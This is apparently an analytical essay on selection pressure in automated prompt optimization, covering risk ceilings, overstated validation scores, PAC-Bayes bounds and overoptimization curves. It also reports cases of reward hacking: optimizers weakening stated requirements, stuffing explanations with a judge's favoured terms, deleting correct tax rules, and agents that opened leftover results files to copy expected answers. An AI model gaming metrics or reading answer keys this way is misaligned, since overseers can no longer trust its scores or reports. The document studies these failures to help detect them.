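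An old objection to agents that aim only for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the work for them. A quantilizer will rarely do this if its base distribution makes that step very unlikely. But adding an optimizer is ordinary in harness search, so a proposer such as MLExpert, which can add a vote among several answers, may often delegate to a further selection step.

### When the proposer receives feedback

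The N × δ ceiling assumes that every proposal is dangerous with probability at most δ. One value of δ covers APE's default mode, where the request never changes. OPRO and GEPA include feedback in their requests, and the proposer might answer some of these with prompts it would almost never write otherwise.

If δ held for every request the loop could send, N × δ would still be valid, however many rounds there were. Nobody can test all those requests. Suppose instead that the firm knows only δ₀, the probability that the loop ends with a dangerous prompt when random feedback replaces the real feedback. A weaker ceiling still follows:

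1. Let b be the total number of bits of feedback in a run, so that there are at most 2ᵇ possible feedback histories.
2. Hold the proposer's random choices fixed. Each history then leads to one final prompt, which leaves at most 2ᵇ prompts that the run could end with.
3. In the worst case, the metric steers the run to a dangerous prompt whenever any history leads to one.
4. The chance that at least one history does so is no more than the sum of the chances for each history. That sum is 2ᵇ times their average, and the average is δ₀.

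The ceiling is therefore 2ᵇ × δ₀. In the simplest case, the only feedback is which of N proposals won, so there are N histories. A winner picked at random is dangerous with probability δ, so the ceiling is N × δ, which matches the earlier one.

Now take a loop that keeps one prompt and proposes an edit at each of 100 steps. It tells the proposer only whether it accepted the edit, and it stops after the fifth acceptance. The number of ways to place at most five acceptances among 100 steps is

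1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 = 79,375,496,

which is about 26 bits. With δ₀ = 1/10,000 the formula gives a number in the thousands, so it rules nothing out. The next table shows how small δ₀ would have to be to keep the ceiling at 1%. (The rows for named optimizers use their published settings.)

| Loop | Possible histories | Bits | δ₀ needed for a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
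| APE, best of 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 1 in 5,000 |
| MIPROv2, choosing from its menu for three modules | 34 million | 25 | 1 in 3.4 billion |
| 100 accept-or-reject steps, at most five acceptances | 79 million | 26 | 1 in 7.9 billion |
| 100 accept-or-reject steps, no limit | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³² |
| OPRO, 1,600 scores out of about 260 | about 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ | 12,800 | 1 in about 2¹²⁸⁰⁷ |

Written criticism raises the ceiling even more. A 400-token critique, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could be any of about 2⁶⁶⁰⁰ texts, so a single critique makes the ceiling vacuous for any δ₀ that a test could establish. Counting GEPA's proposals as independent would give under 7 bits per run, but that count omits all the feedback text its proposer received.

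These ceilings can be far above the true risk. Most critiques that a proposer could receive never occur, and a real one might only point out that the instruction overlooks hospitals. Knowing more about the loop can also lower the ceiling. MIPROv2's combinations for three modules draw on only 54 instructions, all written in advance. If a prompt is dangerous only when one of its instructions is dangerous by itself, the plain count gives 54 × δ, far below 34 million × δ.

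This ceiling can't be lowered for feedback in general, however, because some feedback reaches it. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer containing a certain 26-bit code. A proposer that guesses the code has about a 1 in 67 million chance of putting it into a prompt. If the feedback prints the code, the proposer can copy it into the next prompt every time. Feedback that quotes an answer key or the judge's hidden instructions would have the same effect. A firm can check feedback for such quotes directly, which probably reduces the risk more than counting bits does.

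### A few bits of choosing, many nats of behaviour

Suppose one proposal in 50 contains the refund line, and the metric rewards refunds. Picking the best of 50 proposals applies about 6 bits of selection, and the winner contains the line 64% of the time. The firm uses the stored prompt to answer 10,000 emails a month. Each reply diverges by 6.9 nats from the seed prompt's replies, so the month's replies together diverge by about 69,000 nats.

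The effect of selection depends on the baseline. Under the seed prompt, the chance that all 10,000 replies would offer a refund is 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Under a prompt drawn at random from the same proposer, it is 1 in 50, because one draw settles what happens in all the replies. Choosing the best of 50 proposals raises that chance from 2% to 64%, a factor of 32, and the month's replies as a whole can differ by at most 2.9 nats from those under a randomly drawn proposal. The proposer accounts for nearly all of the 69,000 nats, because one in 50 of the prompts it writes already contains the refund line.

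A guarantee about how rarely the executor offers refunds under its old prompt is therefore of little use once a search can replace that prompt. The guarantee needed would cover how rarely the proposer writes prompts that make the executor offer refunds, including after the proposer receives feedback.

Each bit of feedback can give the search more than one bit of control over the outcome. Imagine a channel with a lock that transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password will transmit, on average, less than a billionth of a bit. Learning those 50 bits raises that to a million. This gain depends mostly on the lock, and the sender needs to know how it operates as well as the password. The same is true of a frozen model. Training built the ability to write refund offers, French or legal threats, and a few words in the prompt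 are enough to call up any of them.

Storing the choice also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose an average of 50 of the month's 10,000 replies are harmful. If selection among drafts causes this, each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and a check of 200 replies will find at least one harmful reply about 63% of the time. If prompt selection causes it, there is a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 replies are harmful and a 99.5% chance that none are. A short trial before release will catch a prompt that fails on every email, but it can easily miss one that fails only on emails about gas leaks.

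### A ledger for one pipeline

Selection in real products happens at several levels. Suppose the firm revises its metric twice, giving three versions. For each version, an engineer runs the prompt search four times because the early results are disappointing. Each search draws 50 independent proposals, and the engineer keeps the most promising prompt from all the runs. For each email, the product then writes eight drafts and keeps the one a judge scores highest. If that draft fails a format check, the product tries again with eight new drafts, up to three attempts in all.

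| Choice | Options | Bits | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals within a search | 50 | 5.6 | Every later reply |
| Searches that the engineer ran again | 4 | 2.0 | Every later reply |
| Versions of the metric | 3 | 1.6 | Every later reply |
| Drafts per attempt | 8 | 3.0 | One reply |
| Attempts per email | Up to 3 | At most 1.6 | One reply |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 600 proposals, or 9.2 bits of selection. With δ = 1/10,000, the probability of storing a dangerous prompt is at most 6%. Someone who looked only at the log of the successful search would calculate an upper bound of 0.5%.

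The last two rows give at most 24 drafts for each email. If the executor writes a harmful reply once in 100,000 drafts under an otherwise safe prompt, selection can raise that to 24 in 100,000. The chance of a harmful reply to a given email is then at most 6% + 0.024%. We add the terms because a harmful reply can come from either a dangerous prompt or an unlucky draft under a safe one. Nearly all of this bound comes from choosing the prompt, although the product generates far more drafts than prompts.

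Retries often contribute less than their limit suggests. If 90% of attempts pass the format check and the limit is three attempts, the expected number of attempts is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11, so the multiplier for retries is at most 1.11 instead of 3. This makes the pass rate worth recording along with the limit. Restarting a search because the score was disappointing is selection, but retrying after a network timeout or restarting after a machine crash is not, as long as the failure is unrelated to what the model wrote.

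There seems to be no survey of which of these entries teams keep, so this is a guess based on where each choice is made. Teams probably keep the number of proposals, which the optimizer logs, and the number of drafts, which is a setting in the product's code. Retries often happen inside a helper function that returns only the final answer. Restarts are the easiest to lose, because the engineer may delete the unsuccessful runs or never mention them. An outer program like VeRO's, which saves every version, would record all the restarts only if the engineer launched each one through it.

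Changes to the metric are probably left out as well, because they look like repairs rather than attempts. Wahi distinguishes adapting to a fixed metric from *co-adaptation*, in which people repair the metric and the next search adapts to the repair. A revised judge prompt, a tuned selection setting or shared memory can carry information from one round to the next. If the engineer also reads the failures and rewrites the proposer's request, that rewrite is written feedback, and the simple product of 600 is no longer a valid upper bound.

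The seed prompt may also have been selected. If the engineer copied it from a colleague, the engineer usually can't find out how many other prompts, if any, the colleague discarded before keeping that one.

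## Why the winning score overstates the winning prompt

Choosing the highest-scoring prompt can also mislead a firm when no candidate is dangerous and the metric measures exactly what the firm wants. Suppose 50 candidate prompts would each label 70% of all possible emails correctly, and the executor tries each one on its own random sample of 100 emails. The scores scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 80%, but it will still label only 70% of new emails correctly. With 1,000 emails per candidate, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points and the expected winning score to about 73%.

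Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each candidate is scored on 100 emails, the winner scores about 82% on average and has a true accuracy of about 74%. With 1,000 emails each, the winner scores about 77% and has a true accuracy of about 76%. The larger sample gives both a more accurate winning score and a better winning prompt.

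### Scoring every candidate on the same cases

Most optimizers score all candidates on the same validation cases, which reduces the effect. A sample with many easy emails raises every candidate's score, so it doesn't help one candidate win over another. If the scores of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If every candidate gets the same emails right, selection adds nothing to the score. An easy sample can still make all 50 candidates look better than they are.

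*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tests prompts for a group of language models that check whether evidence supports claims. The original prompt and all seven alternatives failed on the same 49 of 120 held-out cases.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared the answers that seed prompts and optimized prompts produced on the same test questions. On 49 questions about the legal rule against hearsay, optimization with GPT-4o-mini as the executor turned eight wrong answers right and nine right answers wrong, so 17 answers changed but the number correct fell by only one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, about 14% of answers changed.

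These rates imply correlations of about 0.2 for the hearsay questions and 0.6 for MMLU. In the example with 50 equal candidates, the expected winning score would be about 79% with a correlation of 0.2 and 76.5% with a correlation of 0.6, compared with 80% for independent scores. Candidates within one search may resemble each other more than a seed and a final prompt do, which would shrink the overstatement further. Some of the changes come from randomness in the model, since Mitra and Mahmud saw answers change when they ran the same prompt twice.

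Counting the changed answers is also a quick way to check any claimed improvement. If two prompts are equally good, each changed answer is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so 17 changes typically produce a net difference of about √17, or four questions, by chance. On a 49-question test, that is about 8 percentage points.

### Reusing the validation set

So far we have assumed that the candidates are fixed before any are scored. When later candidates depend on earlier scores, the winning score on the same validation set can overstate the prompt's performance much more.

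Suppose the labels on 300 validation emails are coin flips, so no prompt can be right more than half the time on new emails. A search tries 50 rule sets that each label emails at random. The best one agrees with about 56% of the validation labels. If the search instead combines all 50, reversing those that scored below half and labeling each email by majority vote, the vote agrees with about 63%. With 500 rule sets, the best one scores about 59% and the vote about 85%, while accuracy on new emails stays at 50%.

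Each score contains a little information about the validation labels. Picking one winner uses the information in one score, while the vote adds up the information in all of them. A proposer that combines rules from several high-scoring prompts is similar to the vote, though real rules are rarely so independent and most have some true effect.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies the general problem, in which an analyst chooses each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Machine-learning competitions have the same problem because participants submit many entries and adjust them according to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reveals less information. A participant receives a new, rounded score only if the entry beats their previous best by a set margin, and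 otherwise the old score stands. The paper compares this with a version of the leaderboard used by Kaggle, a competition site, which typically rounds scores only to the fifth decimal place.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs about M/ε³ test cases to keep the error within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases. An engineer who restarts a prompt search on the same validation set is much like a participant who opens another account.

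Optimizers differ widely in how much validation information they pass to the proposer. GEPA uses validation results to choose parents and the final prompt, so the results affect the proposer only by determining which prompt it is given to revise. Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer, RFDPO, gives the proposer validation questions with their correct answers from the second round onwards. As they point out, this makes its validation score partly a training score.

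### Bounds from counting possible prompts

A generalization bound limits how much a score can overstate true accuracy. The simplest one starts with a single prompt chosen before anyone sees the test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, its score on n independent cases exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). For N prompts, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting that chance to 5% gives

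ε = √((ln N + ln 20)/(2n)).

With 50 prompts and 300 cases, ε is 0.107, so we can be 95% confident that no candidate's score, including the winner's, exceeds its true accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. The formula doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent, so it still holds when the candidates are scored on the same cases.

The bound also applies to searches that use feedback, if N counts every prompt that the search could have returned. The earlier loop of 100 proposed edits, which stops after the fifth acceptance, has about 79 million possible sequences of accept-or-reject decisions. If everything else the proposer receives comes from separate training cases, and its random choices are held fixed, the loop can return at most about 79 million different prompts, whatever the validation scores are.

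| Prompts the search could return | ln N, in nats | Largest overstatement with 300 cases (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 0 | 7 points |
| 50, fixed in advance | 3.9 | 11 points |
| 79 million, from 100 edits with at most five acceptances | 18.2 | 19 points |
| 2¹⁰⁰, from 100 edits with any number of acceptances | 69.3 | 35 points |
| Every 500-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 5,756 | 310 points |

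The bound in the last row is vacuous, since no score can overstate accuracy by more than 100 points. Lowering it to 11 points would take about 250,000 test cases. The middle rows show why the Ladder's restricted feedback helps. A search that receives less information about the validation set has fewer possible final prompts.

### Letting a language model set the price

Counting every 500-token prompt gives a string of random tokens the same weight as a sensible instruction. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead weights prompts with a language model, which assigns each prompt p a probability P(p) before the search uses any data. This distribution over prompts is called the *prior*.

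The simple bound divides the 5% chance of failure equally among all N prompts. Dividing it in proportion to P(p), the probability the language model assigns to prompt p, gives each prompt its own bound, with ln(1/P(p)) in place of ln N. More probable prompts therefore get tighter bounds. Akinwande and colleagues use a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which generalizes this to a search that ends with a distribution over prompts. It replaces ln(1/P(p)) with the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior P, and the two are equal when the search ends with a single prompt.

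They tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Their search builds a short prompt for each class one token at a time, adding the token that most improves accuracy on the training images. LLaMA-7B, an open language model, supplies the prior. The table gives error rates for the larger CLIP model they tested, so lower is better.

| Images | Training error | Test error | Bound counting all prompts | Bound with a language-model prior |
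|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 167.5% | 63.4% |

The prior makes the bound much tighter, and in the first three rows the search overfits by less than 5 points. In the last row, the search has only 200 images, and the test error is almost seven times the training error. The bounds assume that CLIP's training data did not include these images, which Akinwande and colleagues couldn't verify.

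A typical prompt search has closer to 200 cases than to the tens of thousands of images in CIFAR-10. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, therefore look for a better prior. They condition the language model on a short text about the task before it assigns probabilities to prompts, so that prompts suited to the task become more likely. They tested three priors with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 150 to 300 comments from ETHOS, a collection of online comments labelled as hate speech or not. The first prior uses no text. The second uses a hand-written sentence saying the goal is to find labels for hate speech detection. The third, called *data-dependent*, uses a text that an optimizer wrote to make four successful prompts from an earlier search more likely.

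ProTeGi then searched for prompts under each prior for 200 steps. In three of the searches below, it minimized the bound, and in the fourth it maximized accuracy alone. The bounds hold with 90% confidence.

| Aim of the search | Prior | Cost in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hand-written | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Bound | Empty | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
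| Bound | Hand-written | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Bound | Data-dependent | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The prompt found by searching for accuracy had the lowest training error, but its test error was 5.4 points higher. This prompt is a long question that lists characteristics such as race and religion. Minimizing the bound under the hand-written prior produced "Is this hate speech?", which is much more likely text and had a lower test error. This suggests that favouring likely text can reduce overfitting, but the 95% confidence intervals for the test errors all overlap.

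The hand-written prior gave a tighter bound than the data-dependent one, so the experiment is better evidence for telling the language model about the task than for learning the prior from data. The theory also requires the error count to exclude any examples that shaped a data-dependent prior, and Madras and colleagues don't say whether the earlier search used separate comments. Even the best bound allows an error of 46.8% when the measured error was 11.2%, so a firm would learn far more from a few hundred held-out cases.

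Long prompts remain a problem for this approach. Even if each token of a 500-token prompt contributed only one nat, the simple bound with 300 cases would be 92 points. For an optimizer such as GEPA, whose instructions can run to several hundred words, counting the prompts the search could have returned is more promising than adding up nats per token.

### Nats of surprise as a count of pressure

The term ln(1/P(p)) also measures optimization pressure. It is the prompt's surprise under the prior, in nats. If the prior is the distribution the proposer draws from before it receives any feedback, a prompt with a surprise of s nats would take about eˢ draws to appear. For a choice among 50 fixed proposals, the term is ln 50, or 3.9 nats, equal to the 5.6 bits of selection counted earlier. When those proposals are independent draws from the prior, the PAC-Bayes version lowers the term to at most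 2.9 nats, the best-of-n limit.

Surprise can greatly overstate the selection that took place. "Is this hate speech?" has a surprise of 17.4 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 36 million prompts, although a person might write it on the first attempt. A long instruction drawn at random from the proposer can have a surprise of hundreds of nats without any selection, because the proposer could have written many other things. A complete log of the search therefore usually gives a tighter count. Surprise is more useful when the log is missing, as with a prompt copied from a colleague, provided that the prior doesn't depend on the test cases.

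As the refund instruction showed, neither count measures how far a prompt moves the model's behaviour.

### Gaps measured in practice

Mitra and Mahmud ran RFDPO on five benchmarks, with between 14 and 32 validation questions per run. Across the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test and the other three each got one more test question wrong. Some runs returned the last prompt instead of the one with the best validation score, so picking the winner doesn't fully explain the gap. Letting the proposer read the cases used for scoring can inflate the score much more. In a separate check, accuracy on the test cases was 95.3% when the feedback included them and 73.4% when it didn't.

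Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used a much larger test set. They ran GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Its score, from 0 to 1, reflects the quality of the citations and drops to zero if the answer is wrong. The search used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the test had 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither set. They ran the search three times:

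| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

Every run improved the prompt, but the validation scores overstated the gain by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. They also ranked the runs badly, since the third run had the smallest validation gain but the second-largest test gain.

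Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, and its size is consistent with that. The spread of the test results implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks. The first run's gap of 0.123 is just under two standard errors, which is not unusual for the best of several candidates. Memorization is a less likely explanation, even though nearly half of the first run's winning prompt consists of training questions with their answers. The prompt gained only 0.090 on those same questions, close to its gain on new topics, and the validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks, so the memorized answers could hardly have helped there.

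The small sample probably matters more than noise in the judge. In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues scored each answer three times and combined the results, which should have narrowed the gap if judge noise were the main cause. The gap was 0.049 with repeated scoring and 0.043 without it, though they ran each version only twice. The type of feedback made a larger difference. When the proposer received one overall score instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, validation scores rose by an average of 0.040, but scores on new tasks fell by 0.021.

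A small validation set can also hide a difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two optimized prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their accuracy on the 120 held-out cases differed by more than 8 points.

The gap between validation and test scores may also depend on whether a prompt relies on instructions or examples. Agrawal and colleagues compared several optimizers and found smaller gaps for GEPA's instructions than for MIPROv2's prompts, which consist mostly of worked examples. Wan and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that examples generalize better. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the results differ because newer models follow instructions more closely and are better at learning from their mistakes. However, GEPA and MIPROv2 also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of examples. On the benchmark of formatting constraints,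 the test set uses kinds of constraint that are absent from the validation set, so a gap there partly reflects a change of task.

Some searches don't noticeably overfit. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) used an automated loop to refine prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge notes. Results on the 150 notes used for refinement were close to those on 150 held-out notes. But the results measured how closely the outputs of different prompts matched, and matching outputs can all be wrong.

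### Where fresh cases stop helping

The standard remedy is to score the final prompt once on a held-out set. That gives a fair estimate for cases from the same source, but the prompt may still do worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often after the search has filled it with narrow rules. *TextReg* (2026) calls this *prompt distributional overfitting*. The firm could test for it with emails from a new group of customers.

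Even those emails won't reveal a flaw that the metric has on every case. DSPy's email metric, for instance, can give an empty list most of the category score. A prompt that exploits this will score just as well on 10,000 new emails as on the validation set. The firm would then have a precise estimate of R̂, the metric's score, but still wouldn't know how far R̂ is from R, the task quality.

The same limit applies to the 500 test tasks in Lumer and colleagues' study, because the same judges scored the validation and test tasks. In a check of 45 citations, the judge of factual support disagreed with a human on nine. In seven of those, the judge had accepted a source that was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. A prompt that produced more citations of that kind could raise its score on all 500 tasks without making the reports more reliable.

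## How optimized prompts exploit a flawed metric, and the checks that catch it

A flaw in the metric can do more harm the longer a search runs. At first, prompts with higher scores usually do the task better too, because bad prompts do poorly on both the metric and the task. Once the easy improvements run out, more of the gains in score come from prompts that the metric overrates. The score keeps rising while task quality peaks and then falls. This is usually called *overoptimization*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, since overfitting comes from learning from examples that are too narrow, while overoptimization comes from relying too much on the score.

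### When more selection lowers quality

Plotting this curve requires measuring true quality at every stage of the search, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the starting point for most later work, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a *gold* reward model (a model trained to score answers). They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's preferences, optimized against the proxy, and tracked the gold score, which eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising.

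Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse what happens under best-of-n. As in the earlier derivation, line up a model's possible answers by metric score on a ruler from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the task quality of the answer at position u. The position of the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average quality of the returned answer is

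f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du.

In an invented example, a prompt whose score is at percentile u, written as a fraction from 0 to 1, has true quality r(u) = u − u¹⁰. Quality rises with the score up to about the 77th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. If an optimizer draws n prompts independently and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt's expected quality is 9n/((n + 1)(n + 10)).

| Draws (n) | Average percentile on the metric | Average task quality |
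|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.08 |

The answers are best when selected from three draws. With ten draws they are no better than unselected answers, and with a hundred they are far worse, even though the score on the metric improves at every step.

The rise and fall in the table is one of four possible curves. Quality can also rise throughout, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Khalaf and colleagues, who list these four, link the curve's shape to how quality changes with the score at the low and high ends of the score range. The curve rises and then falls if quality increases with the score at the low end and decreases with it at the high end. The high end matters most when n is large, because nearly every winner then comes from there.

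Average quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although their theorem rules this out for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose answers are worthless in the bottom half of the ranking, good between the 50th and 90th percentiles, worthless again up to the 99.9th, and good in the top 0.1%. Average quality then rises from 0.40 with one draw to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.05 with 45 and climbs to 0.99 with 5,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The four shapes are the only ones possible if quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Even then, average quality can fall from the second draw onwards if quality peaks low in the ranking.

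In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the metric misleading only for the highest scorers. They compared best-of-n with a softer rule that picks a winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. With only the top 5% affected, the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward from roughly 50 draws onwards. In another experiment, they trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some runs showed true reward rising and then falling as selection increased. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all. Finding the right amount of selection required a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so their method reduces but does not remove the need for a trustworthy measure of quality.

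The formula requires only independent draws and a ranking, so it also applies to APE's default mode, where the draws are prompts instead of answers. In this case, u is a prompt's rank on the metric among the proposer's drafts, and r(u) is the average task quality of prompts at that rank. A firm could draw 200 prompts, have people grade some of the replies each one produces, and estimate the curve for smaller searches. The formula doesn't cover OPRO or GEPA because their later proposals depend on earlier scores.

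Nobody seems to have published a curve of this kind for a prompt search, though one may exist. Wahi's framework paper, which compares weights, selection and text, includes the curve only as a schematic. For prompts, it cites evidence of an exploit and a loss of capability, but no measurements of both of the curve's quantities over a whole search.

### Exploiting a score without changing the weights

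Two papers from 2024 showed that a language model can exploit a score without any training. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues) studied models that receive feedback on their actions. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan and colleagues) found that models that repeatedly revise their own work can start to exploit the evaluator without being prompted to. The pressure to exploit the score acts through the text in the model's input. Later work found similar exploitation in selection among outputs (Khalaf and colleagues), in simulated regulations (SocioHack), and in stored prompts.

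*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such exploits to compression. A score holds far less information than the goal behind it, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. A sound argument and a fabricated one may both pass, and optimization favours whichever is easier to produce. The survey sorts exploits by their target: surface features of the answer, the reasoning behind it, the judge, or the environment, such as test files and logs.

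Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how often prompt optimizers do this. They took 148 prompts whose explicit requirements GPT-4o sometimes failed to meet, such as a minimum number of sentences, and had each optimizer rewrite every prompt separately. Some rewrites changed the requirement to make passing easier. TextGrad turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65", for instance, and other rewrites banned words that the original allowed. A language model then judged whether each prompt was gaming the criteria:

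| Prompts | Flagged as gaming the criteria | Met every requirement in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 12.8% | – |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

No optimizer had touched the original prompts, so the flags on them suggest that the judge produces false positives. The flagged shares are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than as absolute rates. Prompt length may confound even that comparison, because TextGrad's prompts averaged nearly 15 times their original length and PrefPO's nearly five times, and a longer prompt contains more that the judge could flag. "Exactly 65" does satisfy "at least 50", so the change is as much a safety margin as a cheat. But it makes every answer longer than the user requested, and the metric doesn't account for the extra length.

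### A field study of prompt search in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt optimizers for commercial work. It covers about fifty search iterations on ten test suites, nine of legal and commercial documents and one of software. It describes eleven ways the scores went wrong, including biased judges and faulty labels.

This is one author's field report, with no controlled comparison. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, every model comes from one proprietary family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. It can show that these failures happen, but not how common they are.

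#### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

For the compliance suites, human reviewers had decided whether each contract clause broke a rule, marked the offending words and written down their reasons. The metric scored the model on all three, and a judge checked whether the model's reasons matched the reviewers'. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer rewrote the prompt so that the model wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

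Nothing in the record of earlier edits suggested those words to the optimizer, so this is good evidence that a search can discover a judge's preferences by itself. The size of the effect is less certain, because none of the suite sizes that Wahi lists can produce both percentages. The two rates must either pool several suites or cover different sets of cases (3 of 13 and 12 of 15 would fit).

Precision also measures whether the model finds defects, not how well it explains them. The same kind of judge had failed some sound explanations. In one case, the model and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement but explained why differently, and the judge failed the model for omitting a standard phrase. Some of the rise may therefore come from sound explanations that now contained the expected words.

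#### Promoting a broken prompt

Another loop tuned a judge that rates code from 1 to 5, using the judge's average distance from reference scores as the metric. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without the rating fields that the scoring program expected, and the program silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

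A constant guess can have a lower average error than a judge that reads the code. If experts rate three packages 2, 3 and 4, a constant 3 is off by 0.67 on average. A generous judge that rates them 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33, even though it gives the best package the highest rating and the constant can't distinguish between them.

The scoring program could also fail on answers whose content was correct. It crashed when one edit to a prompt changed the requested output from a single record to a list.

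#### Deleting correct rules

A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever the string was missing. It therefore labeled an agreement "compliant" even though the mandatory tax clauses were absent. When the model correctly flagged the omission, the metric counted a false alarm, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from the prompt.

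The bad label would have lowered the score by one point in an ordinary test, but in the search it changed how the model would review every later contract.

#### Tuning a judge on 15 directories

One judge prompt matched the reference score exactly on 12 of the 15 code directories used to tune it (80%), but on 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched on 16 of the other 39 (41%).

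Selection on a small sample can explain much of this drop, but the labels may also have contributed. Senior engineers scored 15 directories, apparently the same ones, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges using a language model's labels as ground truth here, despite arguing against this in the rest of the study.

### Agents that read the answer key

The largest score inflation in the study came from leaked answers, not from a prompt search. In early runs, the agents could open files, and their workspace still contained results from previous evaluations. An agent would list the folder, open a results file and copy the expected answer for its case. On a suite of 47 contract cases, agents scored 100% this way, compared with 68.1% on the same task set-up without the files and tools. Across six suites, the exploited runs all scored 100%, while clean runs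 ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

In the survey's terms, this exploit targets the environment. The frozen model found it while producing answers, without an optimizer's prompt telling it to. A search could still make such behaviour permanent. In three cases, an optimizer proposed an edit telling the model to read files or run commands.

A mistake in the test suite exposed the cheating. One case wrongly required the model to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The runs that exploited the metric reported it, which no honest review would do.

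After the tools were removed, the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file before starting, and four cases timed out as the model kept trying. The optimizer added a line below it with an instruction to skip file access when no tools were available, which fixed two of the cases. Nearly the same text placed above the original instruction, with a statement that it took priority, fixed all four. A correction at the end of a long prompt may therefore fail even when a person would find it clear.

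### Why a better rubric did little

The code judge was too generous. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness despite a memory leak that would crash it under sustained load, while a human expert gave it 1. It described another package's habit of silently discarding every error as defensive. Wahi tried to correct this in six rounds, using all 54 directories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
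|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
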